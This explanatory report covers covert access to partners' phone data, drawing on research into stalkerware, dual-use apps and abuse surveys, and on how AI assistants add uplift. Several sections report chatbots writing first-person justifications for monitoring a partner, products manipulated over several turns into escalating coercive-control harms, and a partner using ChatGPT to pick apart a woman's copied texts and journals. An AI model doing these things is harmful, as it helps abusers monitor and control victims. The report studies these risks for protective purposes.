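# AI assistance for covertly accessing another person's phone data: misuse and how assistants should respond

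## What counts as covert access to another person's phone?

People sometimes ask AI assistants to help them secretly read the messages on someone else's phone, copy its photos or monitor its use. An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Some assistants can also act on a device or inside an account. An assistant refuses when it withholds the requested help and redirects when it offers lawful or safer help instead, and it can do both in one reply.

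For example, a man might suspect that his girlfriend is seeing someone else. They live together, her phone charges in the kitchen overnight, and he learned the passcode when she asked him to read out directions in the car. He asks an assistant how to go through her messages without her noticing.

Covert access means reading, copying or monitoring the data on a person's phone or linked accounts without that person's knowledge and consent. The definition includes linked accounts because much of what a phone holds is also in email, backup and messaging accounts. A man who wants covert access to his girlfriend's data might reach those accounts without picking up her phone.

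Since the two are a couple, researchers would call this intimate partner surveillance, the monitoring of a current or former partner, often as part of wider control. It is a form of technology-facilitated abuse, the use of phones, accounts and other technology to monitor, harass or control someone. A person who is living through abuse, or has lived through it, is called a survivor. Coercive control is a sustained pattern of monitoring, isolation and threats that takes away a person's freedom. Nothing in the kitchen case shows coercive control, because one look at a phone is not a pattern, but his request could be worded exactly the same way if there were one.

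### Knowing the passcode is not consent

Suppose a woman gives a man the code to her phone so he can check directions once. He is able to open the phone, and she gave him permission to open it for that purpose. She didn't give him permission to read her messages, much less to copy them or set up ongoing access to them. People easily confuse the ability to open a phone with these different permissions, usually by assuming that "she gave me the code" means "she doesn't mind".

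Survey evidence suggests that most people distinguish between sharing a passcode and agreeing to have their phone searched in secret. *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (Vogels and Anderson, 2020) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 4,860 US adults from October 2019. Of those who were married, cohabiting or in a committed relationship, 75% had given their partner the passcode to their phone. Yet 70% of all adults said it was rarely or never acceptable to look through a partner's phone without the partner's knowledge. The two groups must overlap considerably, so many people who have shared a passcode still object to a partner secretly looking through the phone.

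Consent also has limits. Someone who hands over a phone to show holiday photos has agreed only to let the other person see those photos. People can also withdraw consent, but the access may continue afterwards. For example, a woman who shared her location with a boyfriend can forget, after they separate, that the sharing is still on.

Access is harder to classify when someone gives up a password under pressure. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) is an interview study with survivors and the professionals who help them. Its 28 participants described victims sharing passwords while the relationship was still good, to prove that their partner could trust them. Later, abusers demanded passwords with threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house". Giving up a password on those terms is not evidence of consent. A search that the target knows about and submits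 to under threat is not, strictly speaking, covert, but the abuser can use the same password to search her phone covertly while she is asleep.

For the purposes of this report, someone who pays for a phone still needs the agreement of the person who uses it before accessing its data. Twenty participants in the same study described abusers who had bought the device the victim used, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared family phone plan. Legal definitions of ownership and consent vary from place to place.

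### The attacker with ordinary access

Most people who covertly access another person's phone are partners, former partners, relatives or housemates, and few are skilled hackers. They can pick up the phone, already share an account with the target, or know the target well enough to guess a password.

Freed and colleagues gave the standard description of this attacker. Working through five New York City centres that offer services to survivors of domestic violence, they held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, among them case workers, social workers, lawyers and police officers. They sorted what they heard into four groups of attack:

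- using ownership of a device or account
- compromising a device or account that belongs to the victim
- sending harmful messages or posts
- exposing private information

Covert access falls within the first two. Hardly any of it took technical skill. At least 16 participants described abusers going through a phone while its user was not looking. Another 26 spoke of "hacking", but when the researchers asked what had happened, the abusers had mostly guessed passwords from things a partner would already know.

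Freed and colleagues call this person a "UI-bound adversary", meaning someone limited to the user interface, the screens and menus that every user sees. He enters the passcode or password that the phone or account asks for, and then has the same powers as the legitimate user. He does not break the software or try to gain deeper control of the device. The interface still gives him plenty of access, because it exists to show the user her own messages, photos and contacts.

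The study is good evidence of how this kind of access works, but weak evidence of how common it is. All 39 survivors were women, nearly all had left the abuser, most of the relationships were heterosexual, and everyone had come through services for survivors. The counts are not rates, because they show how many participants raised a subject, and one case worker may have been speaking for dozens of clients.

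A German survey from November 2026 supports the same picture with a different method. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an*, reported that 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services estimated that abusive use of technology came up in 51% of their consultations. The most common form was direct access to the woman's devices or accounts. According to a digest of the survey on the website anoni.net, *伴侶與家人之間的數位暴力與手機內建的檢查* (2026), the professionals counted 91.2 mentions of such access per 100 consultations that involved technology, compared with 6.3 of Bluetooth trackers and 2.8 of stalkerware. Schwarzbeck mistakenly writes of access in 90% of cases. The figures are not percentages, because one consultation could produce several mentions. Still, direct access was mentioned more than thirty times as often as stalkerware.

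The English edition of the digest, *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), adds that the perpetrators were often current or former partners and family members, though the survey also covered friends, neighbours and people at work. It repeats the survey's cautions that the figures are professionals' estimates for the previous four weeks, that people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond, and that the totals are probably too low, partly because professionals do not always recognise the technology. They are probably most likely to miss stalkerware, which is designed to go unnoticed, so the true ratio may be lower than thirty to one, though only a very large undercount would reverse it.

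### Why ordinary security protects poorly here

Most phone security is designed to stop strangers, such as thieves and fraudsters. Bellini, who studies programmes for abusive partners, notes that designers of protections against phishing and fraud have mainly had financially motivated attackers in mind, which can overlook a partner whose aim is coercion and control. A jealous partner wants one particular person's messages and can keep trying to get them, whereas a fraudster stopped by a good password can move on to another victim.

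Anyone who knows a phone's passcode can unlock it, whether or not they own the phone. End-to-end encryption keeps a message unreadable to everyone between sender and recipient, but it doesn't protect the message once it is on the recipient's screen. Khandkar, Turk and colleagues (2025) write in *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* that, for people watched at home or at work, encryption is ineffective against an adversary who can get at the phone or merely see notifications on its lock screen. They add that in a stereotypical abusive household one person sets up the network, the cameras and the smart speakers, which gives that person an advantage over everyone else who lives there.

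Freed and colleagues point out that earlier research on shared accounts assumed that an account's main user was also its owner. In their interviews, the two were often different people. Professionals usually first advised survivors to get a new phone that the abuser did not own, but many survivors could not afford one, sometimes because the abuser was the household's only earner. At least seven survivors said the abuser regained access whatever they changed and whatever new accounts they opened.

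The researchers proposed remedies. A service might detect when someone with the right password behaves unlike the usual user. A phone might accept a second password that opens a harmless version of its contents, but the researchers doubted that a frightened person could manage this, and thought an abuser would probably become suspicious. Their most practical idea was a safety review before release, in which a designer examines a new feature from an abuser's point of view and removes or changes whatever would help the abuser more than it helps ordinary users.

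### Stalkerware and dual-use apps

Stalkerware is software that someone installs on another person's device to report on its use while staying hidden from that person. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Stalkerware Test 2025* notes that installing it typically takes manual access to the device, so the attacker tends to be someone close by. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the testing organisation AV-Comparatives ran the test, which checked whether antivirus products detected 17 stalkerware apps for Android phones. One product detected all 17 and several others missed only one, but the weakest missed close to half.

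A dual-use app has a legitimate purpose, such as child safety or finding a lost phone, but can also be used to monitor someone covertly. Suppose a mother and her teenage daughter agree to put a location app on both their phones, and each can see that it is running. If the daughter's boyfriend installs the same app on her phone and hides it, he can use it to stalk her. The two cases differ in whether the person who carries the phone knows about the app and has agreed to it, even though the code is identical.

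App stores have tried to write that difference into their rules. Fassl, Anell and colleagues (2022) report in *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* that Google banned surveillance apps from its Android store in October 2020, with an exception for parental control and workplace management apps that do not hide what they do. An app store reviewer can check whether an app conceals its activity but not whether its use is consensual, since that depends on two people the reviewer will never meet. Makers of stalkerware responded by relabelling their products as parental control or moving to websites outside the store. An app's label is therefore poor evidence of its purpose. Fassl and colleagues add that most of the stalkerware found at specialist computer security clinics for survivors is dual-use apps.

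People suspect spyware far more often than they confirm it. Freed and colleagues heard of three cases in which someone had confirmed its presence, for example by having a shop inspect the device, while 15 participants suspected it because the abuser seemed to know too much. Some of them may have been right, since neither they nor the professionals had tools to check. In many cases, though, a shared account or a known password would equally explain what the abuser knew.

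### How common is it?

The most widely repeated estimate is that about one in five adults "engage in snooping attacks on others' phones", as Fassl and colleagues write at the start of their paper. They cite *Snooping on Mobile Phones* (Marques, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2016), which used an anonymous survey experiment to estimate how many people had looked through someone else's phone without permission. In its online pool of participants, 31% had done so within a year. Weighting the data to match the US population lowered the estimate to one in five adults.

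The original claim is narrower than the version people repeat. It covers a single year, some time before mid-2016, in the United States, and it counts looking through anyone's phone, whether a partner's, a friend's or a colleague's. Marques and colleagues expected the share to grow as more people took up smartphones, because those who used their own phones most for personal purposes were also the most likely to snoop.

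For couples, the Pew survey is the better source. Vogels and Anderson found that 34% of partnered adults had looked through their current partner's phone without the partner's knowledge. The share was 52% among those aged 18 to 29 and 13% among those 65 and older. Of those who called this unacceptable, 21% had done it themselves. An undated YouGov poll found that 19% of Americans had gone through a romantic partner's phone without permission. This is close to the older figure of one in five, but the match is coincidental and should not count as confirmation, because the YouGov poll is separate and asked a different question.

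None of these surveys measures abuse. They count someone who looked once the same as someone who read his wife's messages every night for a year. In the Pew data, women were more likely than men to admit to looking (42% against 25%), but that is weak evidence about who monitors a partner as part of coercive control.

Estimates for stalkerware are far smaller than one in five US adults, which is roughly 50 million people. Fassl and colleagues cite a count of 67,500 mobile users who encountered stalkerware in 2019, and a separate estimate that it targeted at least 5,758 people in the United States between March and May 2020. Both figures are minimums because they include only cases that detection tools could find.

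## What help do people ask for, and what does an AI assistant add?

Someone who knows a partner's passcode can look through the phone without help. People ask for help when they don't know the passcode, want ongoing access, are afraid of being caught, or have copied more messages than they can read.

### Seven kinds of request

| Request | What the person wants | Why it matters to the target |
|---|---|---|
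| Recommending a monitoring tool | An app or device that will report on the phone | A single look turns into continuous monitoring, often of location as well as messages |
| Getting past a lock or other protection | To open a phone or account without having the password | The target chose the lock to keep people out, and may rely on it for safety |
| Reaching synced accounts or backups | The same messages and photos, from a copy stored elsewhere | The target can guard the phone closely, or move out, and still have the data read |
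| Gaining a moment with the device | A chance to handle the phone while its user is away or distracted | Ordinary trust at home becomes a way in |
| Staying unnoticed | Access that the target will not discover | The target can't object to the access, collect evidence of it or take precautions against it |
| Sorting or interpreting data already taken | A summary, a search for a name, or a verdict on what the messages mean | Private remarks become accusations, and a wrong reading can put the target in danger |
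| Writing a justification | Words that make the monitoring sound reasonable | The target may come to believe that objecting is unreasonable |

These categories come from research on abuse and from questions posted publicly, not from logs of conversations with assistants, so the order of the rows doesn't reflect how common each request is. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) compiled 28 means of abuse from earlier studies, including passwords, stalkerware, dual-use apps, shared cloud accounts and shared phone plans. They were collecting survivors' questions to test chatbots, but some of the questions they found on Reddit and Quora seemed to come from would-be abusers. One person asked whether any spyware worked properly on two recent iPhone models.

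The man in the kitchen is asking the assistant to help him avoid being noticed. He already has his girlfriend's passcode and can pick up her phone, so he doesn't need a tool or help getting in.

The wording of some requests makes the intent to spy clear, but many requests are less revealing. People often have good reasons to search or summarise a large number of messages, which are usually their own. One request can also lead to another. Someone who has learned which stalkerware to use may next ask how to get access to the phone, and later ask for help with far more text than they want to read.

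Survivors' accounts confirm that abusers gain several of these kinds of access. *The Web of Abuse* (Almansoori, Islam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 63 people who had experienced surveillance by a current or former partner. Of these, 28 said the abuser had got into their devices without consent, 21 said the abuser had monitored their calls or texts, and 10 said the abuser had changed a password to restrict their use of an account. Because the survey recruited only people with such experiences, the figures don't measure how often partners in general do these things.

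### What people could find before chatbots

The help an assistant adds, called uplift, is the difference between what a user can do with it and what they could have done without it. For covert access to phone data, people could already do a lot without an assistant.

Chatterjee and colleagues (2018), in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, measured what a would-be abuser could find through Google and the app stores. They started with a small set of search phrases, then also searched for the completions that the search engine suggested. They found several hundred apps that someone could use to monitor a partner. Dozens were openly spyware, but most were dual-use. The searches also returned how-to guides, video tutorials and paid advertisements. Some makers of dual-use apps encouraged customers, through advertising and customer support, to use the apps on a partner. So an abuser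 could sometimes get individual help from a company years before chatbots were widely available.

People who want to monitor a partner can also get help from strangers online. In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng and colleagues (2020) studied five online forums where people discussed monitoring a partner, three of them in the context of infidelity. They combined measurements of the forums with a close reading of the discussions to build a taxonomy of the tactics that users described or recommended. People asked how to catch a cheating husband or girlfriend, and other users suggested methods. Almansoori and colleagues, discussing research on these forums, call the abundance of suggestions from tech-savvy users "quite shocking".

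In some ways, an assistant is more like a forum than a search engine. On a forum, a person can describe a particular marriage and phone, and the replies can take both into account. But he has to wait for those replies and tell other people what he is planning, and any of them might tell him to drop it.

Almansoori and colleagues later returned to search engines, using the same method of expanding a list of queries. They collected one set of Google results for questions a survivor might ask and another for questions an abuser might ask, then read randomly chosen pages from each set until they had 100 relevant ones. Half of the pages they read from the abuser's set were relevant to monitoring a partner. Of those relevant pages:

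- 55% discussed monitoring a partner explicitly, with little or no warning about law or ethics
- 48% discussed spying on other people, such as children or elderly relatives, in ways that a reader could easily apply to a partner
- 43% promoted spyware
- 35% suggested dual-use apps

The researchers then scored both sets with a tool for assessing patient education materials. The abuser's pages were significantly easier to understand and to act on than the survivor's. Some of the advice for survivors was wrong. For example, 7% of the relevant pages recommended a virtual private network, which encrypts internet traffic, to stop spyware from collecting data. Spyware runs on the phone itself, so encrypting the traffic doesn't stop it.

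By then, apps in popular Android stores no longer openly promoted partner abuse, but thousands still had powerful capabilities that an abuser could easily misuse. Almansoori and colleagues cite this finding from their own earlier check of the stores.

Search results already work well for someone who only wants the name of a tool, so an assistant probably adds little to that request. An assistant could matter more when a general guide doesn't fit the person's situation, or when the person wants something done with the data.

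### One answer instead of ten pages

The closest comparison of assistants with search engines uses questions from victims. For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,797 questions about technology-facilitated abuse from ten years of posts on r/Stalking, a Reddit forum where many people describe being stalked. They entered all the questions into Google. In September 2025, they also put a sample of 50 to three general chatbots (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two chatbots built for survivors of domestic violence.

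The researchers called a reply actionable if most of its relevant technical guidance came with specific steps the reader could carry out. By that standard, between 46% and 88% of the general chatbots' replies were actionable, compared with 11% of relevant web pages and 1% of relevant Reddit threads. The comparison slightly favours Google because it leaves out irrelevant pages but counts every chatbot reply. However, someone using Google can open several pages and piece together an answer.

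This is direct evidence that assistants turn general information into usable steps, but only indirect evidence that they make abusers more capable. The researchers also found 242 questions that seemed to come from people with abusive intent, but removed them because the study was about victims. The results therefore don't show how Google and the chatbots would have compared on those questions.

The gap is probably narrower for abusers, because web pages written for them were already easier to act on than the pages survivors find. An assistant may also refuse to help monitor someone, but it has no reason to refuse to help a victim stop the monitoring. Finally, the chatbots in the study gave relevant answers least consistently on surveillance and tracking, the subject closest to what an abuser would ask about.

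A reply with clear steps can also be wrong or incomplete. Tabassum and colleagues compared the replies with reference answers they wrote from official documentation and other security sources. Across all five chatbots, only 16.8% of replies covered every critical element, compared with 7.8% of relevant web pages. An abuser who relied on one of these chatbots would often have received incomplete instructions. Newer models may well be more accurate.

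### Follow-up questions and patience

When instructions fail, an assistant can ask what happened and suggest something else, which a web page can't do. This might help a person who would otherwise have given up. The comparison by Tabassum and colleagues can't measure this effect, because they asked each question in a new session and recorded a single reply. Prakash and colleagues also evaluated only single replies.

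Some evidence comes from a related subject. Kim (2026), in *Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, summarises an experiment in which she and her colleagues tested commercial AI products on four imagined scenarios of coercive control, including harassment and the production of material for gaslighting (making someone doubt their own memory or judgement). They found that the products could be manipulated over several turns, and that repeated exchanges could escalate the harm. They observed this in a test they designed, and Kim's summary doesn't describe a scenario about getting into a phone, so it is an inference that the same pattern may hold for covert access.

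An assistant may also add patience, though this too is an inference. A friend gets tired of hearing about the same suspicious message, and people on a forum stop replying. An assistant can answer the twentieth question as fully as the first, at any hour. This could keep a jealous person's suspicion going and make each further step easier. It's just as possible that a long conversation gives the assistant more chances to steer the person away from the plan.

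### Fluent justifications

Researchers have directly observed chatbots writing justifications for monitoring a partner. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six AI systems for short first-person messages defending four types of digital abuse, including tracking and monitoring with technology. They also varied the relationship, the history of consent and how strongly the victim had resisted, and wrote five versions of each combination. They ran all 1,600 resulting prompts on each system on one day in December 2025.

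Four of the six systems refused fewer than 1% of the prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them, and the justifications they did write were concentrated in prompts about intimate partners and about monitoring. If a system added a warning but still wrote the message, the researchers counted it as a failure to refuse, because the user would have the text either way.

Lyu and colleagues connect this to older research on how offenders excuse their behavior, for example by denying that anyone was hurt or by claiming to act out of love. Those researchers assumed that an abuser had to produce his own excuses, but a chatbot can now write as many as he wants. Lyu and colleagues also cite evidence that such excuses can themselves harm the victim by discrediting her experience and discouraging her from seeking help.

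The uplift here is easy to overstate, because it doesn't take much skill to write "I only checked because I was worried about you." A chatbot can make the excuse longer and calmer, and fit it to whatever the target said last. That might make it harder to answer, especially for someone who already doubts her own judgement. But the study only counted what the systems wrote, and didn't test whether recipients would have found the messages convincing.

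### Reading what someone has already copied

Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can take someone's journal and generate an assessment of what kind of person wrote it. One survivor says her partner used chatbots in this way.

jessmaeve, in *Chapter One*, an undated essay published under that name on Substack, writes about her partner of 23 years. He gave a chatbot fragments of her texts, pieces of her writing and transcripts of her phone calls, and asked whether she was manipulative or narcissistic. He built a custom model to comb through her journals, poems and essays. He also asked ChatGPT to analyse her tone in the calls, and checked its output against logs and metadata. When she disagreed with the results, he treated her disagreement as an argument to be defeated, and a pause on a call became evasion.

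She knew about the recorded phone line, because he required her to give that number to friends and family. Her account is therefore closer to coerced access than to secret access, at least for the calls, though the people who called her may not have known they were being recorded. A single first-person account can't show how often this happens.

jessmaeve's account shows why this kind of request deserves separate treatment. She writes, "The AI didn't cause this; it furnished the language for it". He already had her words, and the chatbot gave him authoritative-sounding interpretations in reply to prompts that she says he designed to confirm what he believed.

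Assistants can also search and summarise a large archive of copied messages. Few people have time to read years of someone else's messages closely, which has given targets a little accidental privacy even after their data has been copied. A model takes much of that privacy away. The time it saves is easy to infer from what models can do, but evidence about how abusers use this ability is still close to anecdotal. This is probably where an assistant adds most compared with a search engine, which offers no real substitute.

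### When the assistant can act through accounts

So far, the user has had to get the data and give it to the assistant. Personal agents released in 2026 can act through accounts the user connects. Depending on the account and the permissions, an agent may be able to look through messages, report on them and take further actions.

Suppose the man in the kitchen also knows the password to his girlfriend's email, and an AI agent has access to that account. He can now ask for a summary of the week's emails without asking how to find the messages or what they mean. A busy person would ask the same about their own inbox, so his wording no longer gives him away, and the request is wrong only because the account is hers.

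An AI agent that opens someone else's mailbox carries out the access itself, rather than giving advice that the user may or may not follow. A person checking the mailbox by hand has to decide each time whether to look again, and may feel ashamed or lose interest, but an agent told to report new messages keeps doing so until someone cancels the instruction or the connection fails.

The man is still what Freed and colleagues call a "UI-bound adversary". If he can give an agent his access, it can read faster than he can, and he needs no extra skill. The email provider may see only a successful login and an approved connection.

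Connecting an account to an agent can help defenders because it can leave records with both the account provider and the agent's developer, which a printed guide or a friend's advice would not. A developer could also check whether the name on a connected account matches the name of the agent's user. But couples share accounts, people use nicknames, and office assistants manage their employers' mail, so a mismatch would often be innocent. A match wouldn't rule out misuse, because a man can connect a family account that is in his name and receive summaries of messages his wife thought only she would read.

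These concerns are based on what agents can do rather than on a documented case of someone using one to read another person's account. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for whether AI agents assist with manipulative behaviour in relationships. Its codebook draws on research into coercive control, attachment and social influence, and includes labels for secrecy, surveillance, isolation and restrictions on a person's autonomy. The labels describe whether a model's output assists with such tactics and are not meant to diagnose the user or the relationship.

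Labels of this kind should work fairly well when the output is a plan for monitoring a girlfriend. They would work less well for an email summary, because the text could be identical whether the inbox was the user's or hers. A test of account misuse would therefore need tasks in which the request is ordinary and only the account itself could show the agent that it belongs to someone else.

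## What happens to the people whose phones are read?

Suppose the man in the kitchen opens his girlfriend's messages and finds that she has asked her sister whether she can stay for a few weeks, but no sign of another man. He now knows that she is thinking of leaving and who is helping her, and she doesn't know that he knows. He might apologise for looking, but he might also hide her passport to stop her from leaving.

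### From data to control

What a partner learns from reading someone's phone makes some kinds of abuse easier, and surveys show how common that abuse is. The *EU Gender-based Violence Survey* (2026), by the EU's agencies for fundamental rights (FRA) and gender equality (EIGE), draws on 114,023 interviews with women and includes questions about 13 acts of psychological and economic violence by partners. Among women who had ever had a partner, 11.5% said a partner had forbidden them to see friends or take up hobbies, 5.4% said a partner had forbidden them to see their family, and 6.6% said a partner had threatened to harm himself or herself if they left.

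A partner can do all of this without reading a woman's phone, but one who has read it knows which friend to cut off and when a threat is most likely to keep her at home. FRA and EIGE didn't ask what had prompted these acts, so the role of the messages is an inference.

Contacts and call records can expose the people helping an abuse victim. A call to a shelter or a divorce lawyer is revealing even if nobody else hears the conversation. Survivors told Almansoori and colleagues that some abusers monitor calls and texts.

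Offenders can use photos to threaten their victims. In the eight EU countries where FRA and EIGE added questions on technology, 1.1% of women said somebody had shared, or threatened to share, intimate images of them to harm them. The images could be real or manipulated, and the men responsible were most often former partners. The true share is probably higher, because interviewers asked women to leave out anything they had already mentioned. The US Department of Justice found that 29% of people whose stalkers had used technology in 2019 said the offender had posted or threatened to post inappropriate, unwanted or personal information about them. Neither survey shows how the offender got the material. The victim will often have sent it to him willingly, but covert access can also give him pictures she never sent to anyone.

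Monitoring contributes to coercive control when it is constant and the target can feel its effects. If a man keeps mentioning things his girlfriend told only her sister, she may stop telling her sister things, even if she never works out how he knows. Monitoring also tends to come with other abuse. When FRA and EIGE added a question about remote tracking and spying to their list of stalking acts, 1.4% of women said yes to it, but the share who had ever experienced stalking rose only from 15.7% to 15.9%. So roughly six in seven of the women who said yes had also experienced another kind of stalking.

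Getting away from a stalker is disruptive, especially when he is a partner or former partner. Among women with such a stalker, 34.7% had changed their phone number, email address or social media account, and 21.6% had moved home, compared with 2.5% of women stalked by a stranger. If a woman moves but keeps an account that her former partner can still open, he may soon find her new address.

### What the surveys count

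None of the official surveys described here asks people whether someone has secretly read their messages. Even if one did, it would miss any access that people hadn't noticed.

The closest official figures measure stalking, controlling behaviour or the use of tracking technology. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published its latest estimates for England and Wales in October 2026. VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025) summarises US results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which surveyed 15,609 adults between September 2023 and September 2024.

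| What the question measured | Who answered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner ever insisted on knowing where she was in a controlling way, or tracked her | EU women who have had a partner | 10.2% | FRA and EIGE |
| Stalking online, through messages, calls, public comments or published personal material, ever | Women in eight EU countries | 8.5% | FRA and EIGE |
| Someone repeatedly followed or spied on her remotely, for example through an app or her phone's location, ever | Women in eight EU countries | 1.4% | FRA and EIGE |
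| Stalking of any kind in the past year | People aged 16 and over in England and Wales | 3.9% | ONS |
| Stalking of any kind, ever | US women | 22.5% | VAWnet |
| Spying with listening devices, cameras or monitoring software | People in the US whose stalkers used technology, 2019 | 22% | Department of Justice |

The 10.2% figure is the best recent measure of partner monitoring, but it's easy to misread. FRA's announcement of the results, *EU-wide survey highlights scale of psychological, economic, and cyber violence against women*, describes it as the share of women whose partner had monitored or tracked their location. According to the full report, some of these women may have been describing controlling behaviour that involved no technology. A husband who rings every hour to ask where his wife is would count towards the figure.

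The 1.4% figure is closer to covert access, though it covers following and spying rather than reading messages. According to FRA's *EU gender-based violence*, partners were responsible for half of all such tracking and spying. These rates are far below the 34% of partnered Americans who told Pew they had secretly looked through a partner's phone. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, but some gap is to be expected because the phone's owner often doesn't know that someone has looked.

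Cyberstalking figures mostly measure unwanted contact and publication. According to EIGE's *The extent and dire consequences of cyber violence against women and girls*, 23% of women aged 18 to 24 had experienced cyberstalking at some point, compared with 1% of those aged 65 to 74. The older women have had more years in which it could happen, so their lifetime rate would be higher if the risk had stayed constant. But most of them spent their youth offline, and some may have forgotten older incidents.

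A widely reported rise in UK cyberstalking also needs careful interpretation, because the survey questions behind it would not pick up a husband who silently reads his wife's messages. *Cyberstalking has surged by 70% in the UK since 2012, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) covered research on England and Wales. *Online and Offline Stalking Victimisation in the Crime Survey* (Janickyj, Tanczer and Blom, 2026) presents that research, which used answers from 147,711 people between 2012/13 and 2019/20. The research defined cyberstalking by two questions, one about obscene or threatening emails and social network messages, and the other about personal, obscene or threatening information posted online.

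The researchers counted text messages, phone calls and letters in a separate category, which shrank over the same period. Part of the 70% rise may therefore come from harassers switching from texts to social media. Partners or relatives stalked 32% of the victims in the growing category, compared with 69% in the shrinking one. The increase is evidence about online harassment, but it is not much help in judging whether partners are reading each other's phones more often.

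In its newest figures for England and Wales, ONS estimated that 7.9% of people experienced abuse by a partner in the year to March 2026, up from 6.1% a year earlier. It thinks some of the increase is real, but that changes to the questionnaire probably affected its size. ONS also estimated 689,000 incidents of unauthorised access to personal information in the year to June 2026. This total doesn't show how often partners covertly access phones, because it doesn't count partners separately and ONS describes this group of offences as the work of fraudsters.

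Police records miss most of this. In the EU survey, 13.9% of women who had been stalked had reported it to the police. ASIS International's *Fast Facts*, citing US government statistics, says that less than a third of the 3.4 million people stalked in the United States in 2019 reported it to the police.

### Stalking, separation and violence

Stalking and physical violence often come from the same person. FRA and EIGE found that 21.9% of women who had experienced physical or sexual violence by a former partner had also been stalked by one, compared with 3.4% of women whose former partners had not been violent in these ways. Psychological violence, which in this survey includes monitoring, shows a similar pattern in current relationships. Of women whose current partner had been psychologically violent, 34.5% had also experienced physical or sexual violence from that partner, compared with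 0.9% of women whose current partner had not been psychologically violent.

These differences are large, but they don't show that monitoring causes violence. A man may do both because he wants to control his partner. Or he may have been violent first, and started stalking her after she left because of the violence. The published comparisons don't show which came first.

Separation probably matters because a man who lives with his partner can see when she comes in and who calls. Once she has left, her accounts and her phone's location may be his only way of finding out. FRA and EIGE found that stalking by an intimate partner was usually by a former partner. It was more frequent than stalking by other people but more often ended within six months. The agencies suggest that much of it may happen during the break-up, but this is their interpretation, since the survey recorded how long the stalking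 lasted, not when it began.

A narrower causal claim needs less evidence. Whether or not reading a woman's messages makes a man violent, it can help an already violent man find her after she has moved. The survey can't show how often this ends in a killing, because it could only include women who were alive.

A support worker assessing danger can treat monitoring as a warning sign based on the correlation alone. But claiming that denying a man access to the phone would have prevented an assault requires evidence of cause, which these surveys don't provide.

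### Harm beyond the couple

Parents have duties towards their children that partners don't have towards each other, so some monitoring of a young child's phone is ordinary care. It can still do harm, particularly when it is secret and the child is older. *A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Srirag, Masood and colleagues, 2025) lists parental surveillance among controlling behaviours, in the same group as cyberstalking with spyware. If a 15-year-old messages a school counsellor about her father's drinking and he reads her phone, she loses a private way to ask for help, and he knows she asked. After a separation, a child's phone may also travel between two homes, so a father who monitors it can learn where the mother lives.

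Covert access can also reveal that someone is gay or transgender before they have chosen to tell anyone. A mother checking her son's phone for signs that he is buying drugs may learn that he has a boyfriend, and she can't unlearn it. Depending on the family and the country, he could lose his home or face prosecution. Direct figures on outing through a phone are hard to find. VISION's *Online and offline stalking victimisation in the Crime Survey*, a summary of the English and Welsh research, says that lesbian, gay and bisexual people were more likely to experience stalking both online and offline, and more likely to regard their experience as wrong but not necessarily a crime. These findings don't measure how often stalking leads to outing.

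Every copied conversation also includes someone else's messages. The sister in the opening example may have written about her own marriage or her health. She never gave the man her passcode or lived with him. She has no reason to check her own phone, because nobody has touched it. If the girlfriend is a nurse or a teacher, her messages may contain private details about patients or pupils. The surveys count only people who know that someone stalked or monitored them, so they almost certainly miss these people.

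### When the stalkerware company loses the data

Stalkerware usually sends what it collects to the servers of the company that sells it, where the customer can view it. A business the target has never heard of then holds her messages. These businesses often protect the data badly. This Week in Security, a newsletter whose author has received several of the leaked datasets, counts at least 26 stalkerware operations that have been hacked or have otherwise exposed data since 2017.

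One of the largest cases became public in February 2025 and involved the apps Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie. According to Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* (2025), a flaw exposed messages, photos and locations from victims' devices, along with about 3.2 million customer email addresses. Malwarebytes' earlier article, *Millions of stalkerware users exposed again* (2025), attributes 1.81 million of those addresses to Cocospy and 880,167 to Spyic. The researcher who found the flaw and the news site TechCrunch withheld the details because it was so easy to exploit.

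Those numbers count customers, and the number of targets could be quite different. A breach at Catwatchful, an app sold for monitoring children, exposed records of both. Malwarebytes' *Catwatchful “child monitoring” app exposes victims’ data* reports that the database held phone data from 26,000 victims' devices and the email addresses and unencrypted passwords of more than 62,000 customers. The app had more than twice as many customers as monitored devices, perhaps because many people signed up and never managed to install it, so counting customers as victims would have badly overstated the number of people harmed.

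Some leaks expose only stalkerware buyers. TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists* describes the theft of 536,000 customer records from the company Struktura, including names, purchases and partial card details. A leak like this may embarrass the buyers or help an investigator without revealing anything from a target's phone.

Unlike a bank, a stalkerware company that leaks data may have no safe way to notify the person whose photos were exposed, because its customer is the person monitoring her. She may never learn about the monitoring or the leak.

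### Can a security app warn the target?

Someone who suspects her phone is being monitored may struggle to find official advice. Srirag and colleagues used software to classify 52,605 pages from 306 Australian websites, most of them run by government bodies, charities and support services. Less than 1% of the pages on abuse dealt with covert surveillance, economic abuse or long-term controlling behaviour. She might reasonably install a security app instead.

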